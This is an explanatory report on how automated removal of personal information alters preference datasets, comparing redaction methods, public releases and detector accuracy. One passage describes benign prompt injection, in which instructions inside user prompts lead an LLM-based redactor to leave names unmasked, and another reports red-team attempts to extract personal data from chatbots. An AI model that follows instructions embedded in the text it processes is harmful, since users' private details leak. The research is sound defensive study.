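# How automated removal of personal information changes preference data and the models trained on it

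## Preference data, personal information and the ways to remove it

Preference data are records of which of two answers from a language model a judge considered better. The judge may be a paid annotator, a user of a public website or another language model. *LLM-PBE* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence for training a chatbot: pretraining on a very large body of text, then supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given answers to given prompts, and finally reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the model's answers to people's judgments. Developers use preference data in this last stage.

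Real users write many of the prompts in preference data, and some include personal information. Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that people disclose personal details to get accurate answers. On a public chat site, they found one prompt asking for an Italian translation of a business email that included the sender's job title and employer, and another asking for the date of service and the provider's name in a medical report. Such details are personally identifiable information (PII), which identifies a person either alone, as an email address does, or in combination, as a birth date and a town can. Before training on such text or publishing it, many developers use software to find PII and remove or replace it. This whole process is called redaction, though many papers call it scrubbing. The component that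 marks which stretches of text are PII is called the detector.

Redaction usually changes the text of a comparison after someone has judged it. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of the effect, which would compare a model trained on the original preference data with one trained on the redacted version. Most of the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, or from studies of how models trained on preferences respond to other surface features of an answer.

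### One comparison

Suppose a user named Daniel Okafor visits a website that shows two models' answers side by side. He types, "Write a short email to my doctor, Helen Marsh, asking to move my appointment on March 14. I'm the only vet in Ashcombe and it's lambing season. Sign it Daniel Okafor and give my number, 555-0142." Answer A begins "Dear Dr. Marsh," asks for a time the following week, gives the number and closes with Daniel's name. Answer B makes the request in the same words but begins "Dear Dr. Okafor," closes with "Helen Marsh" and leaves out the number. Daniel votes for A.

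The website now holds a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, answer A labeled "chosen" and answer B labeled "rejected". Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that "chosen" means only better than the alternative shown, and both answers may be right or both wrong. Some websites and annotation tools ask for a graded rating, for instance on an eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce it to a binary signal before training. The record also doesn't include the reason for the vote. Anyone who reads Daniel's pair can see that he preferred A because B has the names the wrong way round. But the names are the only evidence of that reason, and they are what a detector looks for.

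### Why developers remove personal details

Legal compliance is one reason to remove personal information. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, describe a French government website on which the public compares chatbots. They filter conversations before publishing them, partly to limit the risk that someone re-identifies a user and partly to simplify compliance with national rules and with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. Publication is itself a reason to remove personal information, whatever the jurisdiction. When LMSYS (2023), the group behind the comparison site Chatbot Arena, published a set of votes, it gave "safe release" as its reason for trying to remove conversations with PII. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, gave the same reason for a later collection of one million conversations.

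Even if a developer never publishes the data, a model trained on it may repeat the personal information it contains. Li and colleagues cite cases in which language models disclosed email addresses and phone numbers from their training text. To keep OpenAI's InstructGPT models from learning customers' details, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, filtered their training prompts for PII. Keeping PII out of the answers that a model learns to write is not enough. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, recovered names that had appeared only in the inputs during SFT, and Daniel's prompt would be such an input.

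### Six ways to do it

Once the detector has marked the PII, the developer has to decide what to replace it with. Here is Daniel's pair under each common choice, if we optimistically assume that the detector has found every name, date and number. The developer would treat the prompt the same way.

| Method | Answer A (chosen) | Answer B (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Dear Dr. Marsh, could we move my appointment on March 14 to the following week? My number is 555-0142. Daniel Okafor | Dear Dr. Okafor, could we move my appointment on March 14 to the following week? Helen Marsh |
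| Deletion | Dear Dr. , could we move my appointment on to the following week? My number is . | Dear Dr. , could we move my appointment on to the following week? |
| Generic mask | Dear Dr. [REDACTED], could we move my appointment on [REDACTED] to the following week? My number is [REDACTED]. [REDACTED] | Dear Dr. [REDACTED], could we move my appointment on [REDACTED] to the following week? [REDACTED] |
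| Typed placeholder | Dear Dr. NAME, could we move my appointment on DATE to the following week? My number is PHONE. NAME | Dear Dr. NAME, could we move my appointment on DATE to the following week? NAME |
| Numbered placeholder | Dear Dr. NAME_1, could we move my appointment on DATE_1 to the following week? My number is PHONE_1. NAME_2 | Dear Dr. NAME_2, could we move my appointment on DATE_1 to the following week? NAME_1 |
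| Surrogate | Dear Dr. Lindgren, could we move my appointment on May 2 to the following week? My number is 555-0177. Peter Hale | Dear Dr. Hale, could we move my appointment on May 2 to the following week? Ruth Lindgren |
| Record exclusion | (no record) | (no record) |

Deletion, the crudest method, leaves ungrammatical sentences and no sign that anything is missing. Presidio, Microsoft's redaction toolkit, calls this "redact," though the word usually has a broader meaning. Masking is any method that replaces PII with a token, called a placeholder. A generic mask uses the same placeholder for every kind of PII, so a reader has to guess from context whether a name or a phone number is missing. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) chose a generic mask for their experiments because it gives the most privacy, and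 they accepted some loss of usefulness.

A typed placeholder replaces personal information with a tag that records its type, such as PHONE_NUMBER. Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer* does this by default. OpenAI uses the same format to demonstrate Privacy Filter, a small detector with downloadable weights that covers eight categories of PII. The company released it on April 22, 2026, for uses that include cleaning AI training data, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). In the demonstration, an email from Maya Chen to Jordan comes out with PRIVATE_PERSON in place of both names. That does no harm in a single email where the roles are obvious, but in Daniel's pair, giving every name the same placeholder erases the mistake that decided the vote. Both answers now greet "Dr. NAME" and close with "NAME," and the only remaining difference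 is that A has a sentence about a phone number, with a placeholder in it.

Numbered placeholders distinguish the people in a text. Microsoft's *Use Presidio Anonymizer for Pseudonymization of PII data* demonstrates them on two sentences about Peter, Heidi and Nicole. Every "Peter" becomes PERSON_1 and every "Nicole" becomes PERSON_0, so a reader can still tell who gave the book to whom. Numbered placeholders also preserve the swap in Daniel's pair, but only if the software numbers each person consistently. It has to treat "Marsh" and "Helen Marsh" as one person, and Microsoft's sample code, which looks up the exact string, would give them different numbers. It also has to use the same numbering across the prompt and both answers. If it redacts each answer separately and numbers the names in order of appearance, both answers will read "Dear Dr. NAME_1" and close with "NAME_2," and the mistake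 will again be invisible.

A surrogate is a realistic invented value. *Presidio Anonymizer* can call on a Microsoft health-data service that generates medically appropriate ones. The argument for using surrogates in training data is that the text still looks natural. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) accepts short tags for compliance displays but argues that they fail where developers want natural-looking text, with fine-tuning data as the main example. Like numbered placeholders, surrogates require a record of which replacement stands for which original value. If a program drew a new random name for every mention, answer A would become an email addressed to one stranger and signed by another, neither of whom appears in the prompt. Presidio can also hash or encrypt a value, or overwrite some of its characters,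 such as the last four digits of a phone number.

Record exclusion avoids these problems by dropping the entire conversation. The site that Termignon and colleagues run drops a conversation, along with its votes and reactions, when the detector finds personal data in it. They are looking into masking individual spans, but for now they consider the risks of incomplete masking, distorted meaning and remaining identifiability too large. The remaining pairs are intact, but the loss is presumably uneven, since people mention names more often when they want help with a letter to a doctor than with a sorting algorithm.

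### What a redacted record can still reveal

Names, phone numbers and addresses are direct identifiers, because each can be enough to single someone out. Indirect identifiers, or quasi-identifiers, single someone out only in combination. Lukas and colleagues cite an estimate that gender, birth date and postal code together identify between 63 and 87 percent of the US population. Daniel's prompt contains an indirect identifier, "I'm the only vet in Ashcombe". A detector that looks for names, dates and numbers would miss it, but anyone in Ashcombe could name the vet. None of the eight categories in OpenAI's filter covers occupation.

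For the same reason, pseudonymized data are not anonymous. Pseudonymized text has artificial identifiers in place of real ones, and someone with the key, or with enough outside knowledge, can recover the originals. Microsoft's demonstration uses the saved table of names and numbers to restore Peter, Heidi and Nicole to their sentences. Data are anonymous only when nobody can realistically identify the person. Destroying the table helps, but if Daniel is NAME_2 in forty conversations, a reader can still pool the clues from all forty. Lukas and colleagues count consistent pseudonyms as a weaker form of redaction for that reason. OpenAI states that Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool."

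### How a model learns from a pair

There are two standard ways to train on preference pairs, and both work on the difference between the answers.

In the older one, the developer first trains a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the score. The link between scores and votes is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the probability that one item beats another in a comparison. Lambert gives it in this form, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one and $r$ the score:

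$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a 73 percent chance of winning the vote. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same result, because only the difference counts. Training adjusts the reward model to make the actual votes as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the actual vote. If the reward model gave Daniel's pair 73 percent, the penalty would be 0.31. If the scores were reversed, it would be 1.31. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to write answers that score well.

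Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to raise the reward while keeping the chatbot close to its starting point. They show that the best possible chatbot for a given reward has an exact mathematical form, and they then turn the equation around, so that the reward becomes a function of the chatbot's own probabilities plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Both answers share the prompt, so that term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The result goes into the Bradley-Terry formula and yields the penalty for one pair:

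$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the chatbot in training assigns to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the two models close. Each update pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, and pushes hardest on pairs the model currently ranks the wrong way.

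A reward model takes redaction placeholders as input, so they can influence a chatbot only through the model's scores. DPO training raises the probability of the chosen answer itself, so if that answer contains "Dear Dr. NAME," the update favors those words, including the placeholder.

### The vote comes first

Public comparison sites can't easily redact personal data before the vote, because visitors want answers to the prompts they wrote. On the French site, a visitor writes a prompt, reads two unlabeled answers and votes. A language model checks the conversation for personal data only afterwards, before publication, so the vote concerns the original text. Paid annotation can follow the same order. According to Yu and colleagues, the InstructGPT team asked annotators to remove PII from the prompts before training, so the annotators had to read it. Yu and colleagues count this exposure as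 a privacy risk separate from anything the model might later repeat, and redaction after annotation can't prevent it.

If the developer masks personal information, the voter's label stays the same but the text it was based on changes, whereas excluding records leaves the remaining pairs as the voter read them. For example, Daniel compared an email to Dr. Marsh with an email to Dr. Okafor. With typed placeholders, the reward model receives two emails to Dr. NAME and a label showing that a person preferred the one containing PHONE.

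Redaction and voting can also happen in other orders. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) describes a service that replaces PII with numbered placeholders before a prompt reaches the language model, and that can put the real values back into the reply. The paper covers live prompts, not training data, but if such a service collected votes, its users would judge the restored emails while its logs held the placeholder versions, which would create the same gap. Yu and colleagues avoid the gap by using the same invented prompts for annotation and training. The prompts come from a text generator trained on real prompts under differential privacy, a method that adds noise so that the result provably depends little on any single record. In their RLHF experiment, on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the invented prompts did about as well as real ones. Where the judge is a language model, the developer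 can run it again on the redacted answers. The developer can't do the same with Daniel, who has left the website by the time his two emails to Dr. NAME are redacted.

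## How public preference datasets handle personal information

Organizations that publish people's votes on chatbot answers have usually dropped the conversations in which they found personal information and left the rest as written. LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two large collections of ordinary chats, use masking instead. Neither includes votes, but researchers have used prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M for RLHF, so its placeholders for personal information could end up in preference training too.

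Most publishers say little about how they found personal information or how much they removed. The table below compares the LMSYS and French datasets with two others. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) was published with 38,961 conversations in which paid workers tried to get harmful answers out of Anthropic's chatbots. In 2025, Chatbot Arena, then called LMArena, released 140,000 conversations with votes.

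| Release | Votes included? | Detector | Treatment | Amount affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic red-team data, 2022 | No, only a success rating per conversation | Regular expression | Removal | Not given |
| Chatbot Arena Conversations, 2023 | Yes | Not named | Removal of conversations | Not given |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, 2023 | No | Not named | Removal of conversations, plus numbered placeholders for names | Not given |
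| LMArena, 2025 | Yes | None described in the announcement | None described in the announcement | Not given |
| compar:IA, since 2024 | Yes | Language model | Removal of conversations with their votes | About 5% of conversations |

### Why compar:IA drops whole conversations

The French government's chatbot comparison site, compar:IA, had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 7, 2026. Visitors don't need an account, and Termignon and colleagues store no names or email addresses, only short-lived session identifiers. Any personal information in the dataset is therefore in the conversations.

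The site's language-model filter for personal or sensitive information removes about 5 percent of conversations before publication. Termignon and colleagues don't give a separate figure for votes, but at the same rate the filter would remove about 12,500.

Daniel's pair illustrates the three risks that keep the team from masking personal information instead. A detector could catch "Helen Marsh" in the prompt but miss "Marsh" in answer A. Typed placeholders would hide the fact that the names were swapped. Daniel could still be identified after masking because he is the only vet in Ashcombe. The team doesn't measure these risks.

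Missed detections also matter less for exclusion than for masking. Daniel's prompt contains two names, a date and a phone number. If a detector has an independent 90 percent chance of catching each one, it will catch all four, as complete masking requires, only 66 percent of the time. It will catch at least one, which is enough to drop the conversation, 99.99 percent of the time. The true advantage is smaller because real misses tend to cluster, since an unusual language or format can make a detector fail throughout a conversation. False alarms do more damage under exclusion, because a single one removes the whole conversation and its vote.

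If the detector misses all the personal information in a conversation, the conversation is published unchanged. Anyone can then report the information through a public form on the site, and the maintainers remove the conversation by hand.

The team also keeps the raw data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and allows access only for research. A researcher with access could run part of the missing experiment by training one model on the raw votes and another on the filtered ones. The license doesn't allow training on answers from proprietary models or from some open-weight ones, so the researcher would have less data to choose from.

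### What filtering leaves behind

LMSYS announced 33,000 conversations with votes in *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023). Yu and colleagues later checked how well LMSYS's attempt to remove PII had worked. After setting aside duplicates and very short prompts, they asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to flag sensitive passages in the remaining 12,472 prompts. It flagged more than 6,000 passages, in more than a fifth of the prompts.

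Most of the flagged passages were false alarms, such as mentions of characters from *The Great Gatsby* or executives in a news story. Yu and colleagues reviewed 150 flagged passages by hand in each of six categories. They confirmed 21 percent of the full names, the lowest rate, and 41 percent of the job titles, the highest. Even the lowest rate implies more than 1,200 sensitive passages in the published data. Not all of these are failures of LMSYS's filter, because the researchers counted employers, job titles and specific dates as sensitive, and LMSYS may never have looked for them.

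Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic searched for personal information with a regular expression, a written pattern that software matches against text. They list addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers, and driver's license and passport numbers as its targets, but not names. They removed the conversations that matched, but warn that some personal information may remain.

At each turn of the conversations, a worker saw two possible answers and chose the more harmful one. Anthropic used these choices to train a preference model that scores harmlessness. In one cluster of 916 attacks, workers tried to get personal information out of the chatbot. Some of the answers contained invented details, including an address that doesn't exist. The researchers couldn't easily check whether other details, such as Social Security numbers, were real, so they removed both real and invented details.

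This probably skewed what the public can learn from those attacks. The filter removed conversations in which the chatbot gave an address, even an invented one, whereas a refusal contained nothing for the pattern to match. The published data would overrepresent refusals and make the chatbot look less likely to give out addresses than it was. Ganguli and colleagues don't report how many of the 916 they removed, so the size of the effect is unknown. Anthropic kept the raw data, and the researchers describe the filter as a step before publication, not before training.

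In LMArena's 2025 release, one conversation can produce several votes, so a publisher removing personal information must also decide how much of the conversation to drop. Visitors can continue after voting, and the site then passes the earlier exchange to two new models. About 30 percent of votes come from these later rounds, and one session contains 118. Each vote has its own row in the dataset, with the full conversation up to that point. A name in the first prompt therefore reappears in every later row, and a publisher that dropped every row containing a name could lose an entire session over one early mention.

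### What later users do with placeholders

LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from April to August 2023, some from side-by-side comparisons on Chatbot Arena. The release doesn't include users' votes, though Zheng and colleagues used votes to select 39,000 conversations for a supervised fine-tuning experiment. They say they tried to remove conversations containing personally identifiable information and otherwise left the text unprocessed. But the published conversations also contain numbered placeholders such as NAME_1.

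Yu and colleagues removed every conversation that contained a masked name or that OpenAI's moderation software had flagged as inappropriate before using the dataset. This cut the English prompts from about 780,000 to about 500,000. Their paper doesn't count the two groups separately, but Zheng and colleagues count only 54,427 flagged conversations in the whole dataset. Masked names must therefore account for at least 225,000 of the 280,000 removed prompts, or about 29 percent of the original English prompts.

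The French site, by comparison, loses 5 percent. Duplicates may distort the LMSYS figure, because Yu and colleagues removed them only later, and the two sites have different visitors. But the criterion probably matters more. A conversation can contain a name without containing anything private, and the French detector can take that into account. Someone who receives LMSYS-Chat-1M has to keep or drop both kinds of conversation together, because a placeholder doesn't indicate whether it replaced the name of a patient or of a character in a novel.

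The loss also affects later work. Yu and colleagues trained the generator for their invented prompts on the remaining ones, none of which had a name masked by LMSYS. They also drew test prompts from this set. They found that invented prompts worked about as well as real ones. This may well hold for prompts without masked names, but the LMSYS test prompts can't be used to measure how losing the others affected the results.

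*MemBubble* (2026) is a benchmark of how a chatbot's memory of past conversations affects the variety of its answers. Its test cases come from conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat that reveal a user's tastes, such as a favorite programming language. The researchers removed every candidate with a placeholder because, they explain, the missing text can hide important information about the user's preferences. They allowed up to three placeholders in the unrelated conversations that fill out each user's history. The benchmark uses stated tastes rather than votes between two answers, and it doesn't train a model, but masking creates the same problem in Daniel's pair.

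Developers who keep the placeholders take a different risk, that their models will learn to write NAME_1 in answers.

### Which conversations disappear

Record exclusion would do little harm to the mix of prompts if personal information were spread evenly across them, but it isn't. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, measured the differences in WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's models from people who agreed to share their data in exchange for free access. The researchers sampled 5,000 English conversations, at most one per internet address. GPT-4 sorted them by task and topic, and a commercial Microsoft detector looked for PII. For a selection of tasks, these are the shares in which it found a person's name:

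| Task | Conversations with a detected name |
|---|---|
| Stories and scripts | 89% |
| Role-playing | 89% |
| Personal advice | 63% |
| Editing text | 54% |
| Translation | 48% |
| Emails and other communications | 46% |
| Explanations and practical advice | 27% |
| Writing code | 22% |
| Editing code | 16% |

Suppose a dataset has 100 stories, 100 emails and 100 requests to edit code, and its publisher drops every conversation with a detected name. At these rates, 11 stories, 54 emails and 84 code requests would remain. Code would grow from a third of the dataset to 56 percent, while stories would shrink to 7 percent. A reward model trained on the remainder would learn mostly from people's judgments of code.

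The figures support the expectation that emails disappear more often than programming questions, but give less support to the idea that medical conversations are especially likely to disappear. The detector found names in 28 percent of conversations about healthcare, compared with 41 percent for job, visa and other applications, 68 percent for emotions and mental health, and 72 percent for personal relationships. Law wasn't among the topics, so the figures don't show whether legal questions disappear more often. Excluding conversations that contain names would remove fiction most often, although many of those names belong to fictional characters. It would also leave in many conversations that people would rather keep private, since someone can ask about drugs or sex without naming anyone.

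These rates don't translate directly into losses at other sites. WildChat's publishers had already masked the text with Presidio, so Mireshghallah and colleagues counted only the names it had missed. They also suspect that some people used WildChat for requests they didn't want to send directly to OpenAI, which would increase the share of erotic fiction. A detector that recognizes fictional characters would drop far fewer stories. The low total at compar:IA suggests that its language model may recognize them, but Termignon and colleagues don't break down the exclusions by topic.

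Health accounts for 3.2 percent of the topic labels on compar:IA's prompts and law for 3.5 percent, so a filter that removes 5 percent of all conversations could in principle remove nearly everything in either category. The team's explanation for the scarcity of legal and medical prompts is that visitors hold back because they know their words may be published. Filtering could also contribute, and only a comparison of the raw and filtered data would separate the two causes.

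When a personal-information filter removes many emails from a preference dataset, a developer can partly correct the imbalance by giving the remaining emails more weight in training. But most of the remaining emails contain no names. If the filter works, it removes every pair in which one answer greeted the wrong person or signed with the wrong name. Extra weight on the remaining emails can teach a reward model about tone and length, but it can't replace the lost votes on those mistakes.

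### Chats that companies keep

AI companies also train on conversations they never publish. King, Klyman and colleagues analyzed the privacy policies of six US developers and found that all six appear to use their users' chats to train their models. Privacy policies can't show how much a redaction step changed or removed, because measuring that requires counts from before and after the step.

The public datasets are also an uncertain guide to the data companies hold. People who keep confidential work off a public comparison site may well bring it to a private chatbot, so redaction would probably affect a larger share of a company's own data. A filter applied before publication also doesn't reach every copy of a public conversation. LMArena's *Privacy Policy* warns that the outside companies whose models it uses may access and use the personal information visitors share. If Daniel had written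 to his doctor there, the filter could have kept his number out of the dataset, but the companies behind answers A and B might already have had it.

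## How detectors find personal information, and where they fail

A detector has to find personal information before a developer can mask it or drop the conversation that contains it. Recall is the share of the personal information that the detector finds, so low recall leaves names and addresses in the data. Precision is the share of its detections that are personal information. Low precision leads to over-masking, in which placeholders replace harmless text such as a company name or a drug dose.

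### Inside a conventional detector

WildChat's publishers used Presidio, a Microsoft toolkit that combines several recognizers. Each recognizer looks for particular types of PII, using rules, machine learning or both.

Phone numbers, email addresses and credit card numbers have predictable formats, so regular expressions can find most of them. With Microsoft's pattern recognizers, a developer can add validation rules and a list of context words. A rule for credit card numbers, for example, can check their checksum, which only about one in ten random strings of digits would pass. Daniel's "555-0142" has no checksum and could just as well be a part number, but the word "number" in front of it makes a phone number more likely.

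Names and places have no fixed format. "Marsh" may be a doctor's surname or a wetland, and no pattern separates "Ashcombe" from other capitalized words. Presidio finds names and places with named-entity recognition (NER), in which a model trained on annotated text labels every word. The labels usually mark "Helen" as the beginning of a person's name, "Marsh" as its continuation and "asking" as outside any name. The model also uses the surrounding words, so "my doctor, Helen Marsh" should be easier to recognize than "Marsh" alone.

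Presidio gives each detection a confidence score, which a nearby context word can raise, and discards detections that score below a threshold. A lower threshold catches more PII but causes more false alarms. Microsoft sets the default to 0, which discards nothing. The software company deepset offers a version with a default of 0.35 and suggests a higher value, such as 0.7, to developers who need high confidence in each detection. Equalify, a university project that screens course materials, uses 0.85. It has also turned off the recognizers for people, dates and locations, because they often mistook technical terms, company names and job titles for PII. Because settings vary this much, readers who know only that a dataset's publisher used Presidio can tell little about what was removed.

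Each remaining detection has a start, an end and a type, and the software replaces the text between the start and end with a placeholder. If the boundaries are wrong, part of a name may remain, as in "Dr. PERSON Marsh." If only the type is wrong, the text is still removed, but a typed placeholder will mislabel it, for example by replacing a town's name with PERSON.

### What language models change

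OpenAI's Privacy Filter also labels text, but it began as a small language model trained to generate text. According to its model card, OpenAI then replaced the output layer so that the model assigns labels instead (OpenAI, 2026). For each token, which is a word or part of a word, the model gives probabilities for 33 labels. One label is for ordinary text, and the other 32 combine the eight types of PII with four positions: the beginning, middle or end of an item, or an item only one token long. A final step chooses the best overall sequence of labels and rules out impossible ones, such as an end without a beginning. Developers can adjust this step to favor recall or precision.

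Privacy Filter also has a narrower target than ordinary NER. An NER model marks both Jay Gatsby and Helen Marsh, since both are names of people. OpenAI trained Privacy Filter to mark only private people, and to mark dates only if they identify someone. The company warns, though, that the model sometimes masks public entities. A developer who wants a different policy has to train the model further, because it doesn't take instructions.

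With a general-purpose language model, a developer can describe in a prompt what to remove. In *PRvL*, Garza, Kotal and colleagues (2025) had a range of models replace personal information in text with placeholders. Without examples or special training, the models often failed to produce a masked sentence. Some also invented placeholders. One turned "Thank you for your interest" into a sentence ending with a NAME placeholder. In a preference pair, an invented placeholder would stand for something that neither chatbot wrote and the voter never saw.

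Preference data pose a particular problem for this kind of detector because the prompts are themselves instructions, and a model that is supposed to redact a prompt may follow it instead. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, call this benign prompt injection. In their example, a user asks a chatbot to rephrase a passage and keep the surname "Adomite" unchanged even if it looks like a typo. A redaction model that follows the request will leave the name in place. The researchers tested the effect on Clio, a system Anthropic uses to summarize conversations with Claude while protecting users' privacy. When the text contained such instructions, names that resemble other words were up to four times as likely to be missed. Requests to edit, translate or proofread often ask a chatbot to keep certain words, so preference datasets probably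 contain many similar cases.

### Accuracy by type of information

Nobody knows where all the PII is in a large collection of real chats, which makes recall hard to measure. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, avoided this problem by inserting the PII themselves. They took medical and legal questions and answers from Reddit and invented users with names, dates of birth, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses, matching each user to the age, sex and history in the questions. A language model then extended the conversations with requests that needed those details. In one, a patient asks for an email to her doctor about an appendectomy, and the answer includes her date of birth, phone number and email address. Each invented user appears in about two and a half conversations on average.

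The researchers fine-tuned models on these conversations, once as written and once after Presidio had masked them, mainly to test how much PII an attacker could recover. They also checked how often the models wrote placeholders in their answers. The training was supervised fine-tuning, with one answer per question and no votes. But many of the requests resemble Daniel's, and because the researchers knew which PII they had inserted, they could measure Presidio's accuracy. In the first two columns of figures, a detection counts only if Presidio also assigned the right type.

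| Type | Precision | Recall | Recall, ignoring type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phone number | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Person | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Web address | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Location | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Date or time | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Presidio found every email address and never labeled anything else as one. It masked nearly all phone numbers but mislabeled about a fifth of them. Locations were the hardest to find, perhaps because they can be cities, street names or full addresses. Presidio missed some street addresses and ZIP codes and labeled others as people. It often replaced the names and addresses of clinics and law firms with PERSON or DATE_TIME.

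Presidio caught all the dates of birth that Furukawa and Oprea inserted, but it made almost seven wrong date masks for each correct one. They found medication quantities and ZIP codes among the false alarms. Some of the others may count as false alarms only because of how the test was scored. Presidio looks for any date or time, so masking the date of an operation would presumably count as a mistake, even though many hospitals would want that date removed. Masking a dose is plainly an error, and in a medical preference pair the dose may be why the rater preferred one response.

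The table gives the medical results, and the legal ones match in every cell. This is odd, since legal questions seldom mention drug doses. The results may match because most of the errors come from the added exchanges, which the same language model wrote for both datasets. The two sets of results are therefore weaker evidence than two independent tests would be.

The recall of 0.99 for names is probably too high an estimate for real chats, because Mireshghallah and colleagues detected many names in WildChat after Presidio had masked it. WildChat's publishers may have used different settings, and some of those detections may have been false alarms. But real users also misspell names and leave out capitals, which is less likely in emails written by a language model.

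### Why published scores disagree

OpenAI reports that Privacy Filter has an F1 score of 96 percent on PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic dataset. F1 combines precision and recall into one number. The same model scores 0.58 out of 1 on the benchmark in *REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026). The two benchmarks use different text and different scoring.

Brynjólfsson and colleagues collected 200 documents, about half of them based on real ones, including bank statements, hospital discharge summaries and server logs. A typical document contains 108 annotated items, compared with three to seven in the samples of three widely used synthetic benchmarks. The researchers distinguish mandatory items, which a detector should always mask, from contextual ones, which are sensitive only in some circumstances. Their measure, the R-Score, is

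$$\text{R-Score} = \frac{\text{mandatory items covered}}{\text{mandatory items} + \text{contextual penalties} + \text{false-alarm penalties}}$$

A detector earns partial credit for masking part of a mandatory item. Leaving a contextual item alone or masking it completely normally doesn't affect the score, but masking only part of it lowers the score.

People disagree about whether to mask contextual items. In one study, 85 participants masked 89 percent of the mandatory items but only 48 percent of the contextual ones. Some masked nearly all the contextual items and others hardly any. They would probably also disagree about Daniel's "only vet in Ashcombe". On the 48 documents used to compare people with models, the participants' pooled decisions scored 0.77, Privacy Filter scored 0.64, and GPT-5.4, a much larger general-purpose model that OpenAI has since replaced, scored 0.81. Across all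 200 documents, the highest average for any model was 0.71.

To see how much the choice of measure matters, suppose a 100-word text contains ten one-word items of PII, all of them mandatory. A detector masks eight, one of them with the wrong type, and also masks two harmless words. Here is the same result on the measures from three studies:

| Measure | Used by | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall, ignoring type | Furukawa and Oprea; Garza and colleagues | 0.80 and 0.80 |
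| Precision and recall, right type required | Furukawa and Oprea | 0.70 and 0.70 |
| Accuracy over all words | Garza and colleagues | 0.96 |
| SPriV (lower is better) | Garza and colleagues | 0.02 |
| R-Score | Brynjólfsson and colleagues | 0.67 |

Accuracy is high because most of the words are harmless and the detector left them alone. SPriV divides the number of exposed PII tokens by the length of the whole output, so the same two leaks would score 0.002 in a text ten times as long. The R-Score is lower than precision or recall because it penalizes both misses and false alarms.

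Detectors can also learn patterns specific to one dataset. Garza and colleagues tested theirs on PII-Masking-300k, where a conventional NER model already reached a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.98, for an F1 score of 0.94. Privacy Filter's 96 percent is therefore less impressive than it sounds, although OpenAI regrouped the dataset's labels and left out types that its model doesn't cover. On a second English dataset, the NER model's recall fell to 0.74, and the recall of a Llama model they had trained to redact fell from 0.96 to 0.70. Several figures in the paper's text don't match its tables, so small differences between its models mean little, but these drops are large.

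Developers who need high accuracy on unusual text may have to train their own detector. BigCode, an open collaboration that builds language models for programming, found that neither regular expressions nor commercial software worked well enough on source code. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023), the project paid 1,399 people to annotate personal information in code, and a detector trained on their annotations reached an F1 score of 90 percent. No comparable test exists for pairs of chatbot answers, so none of these benchmarks provides an accuracy figure for preference data.

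### Languages and names

Conventional NER can fail badly on languages it wasn't trained on. When Garza and colleagues ran their English NER model on other languages, precision fell from 0.91 to 0.41 on Spanish and 0.30 on Italian. Recall stayed near 0.9, so the model still found most of the PII but also masked a lot of ordinary text. The Llama model kept a precision above 0.96 in both languages. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter may also perform worse on text that isn't in English or doesn't use the Latin alphabet. A multilingual preference dataset could therefore contain many more misplaced placeholders in one language than in another.

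An unusual name can also be hard to detect in English because it happens to resemble the name of something else, even if it is ordinary elsewhere. Pham and colleagues gathered about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of something such as a place, an organization or a mineral. "Adomite," for example, is one letter away from the mineral adamite. The researchers put each name into short passages that would make sense for either a person or a thing. Twelve language models had 20 to 40 percent lower recall on these names than on popular American first names.

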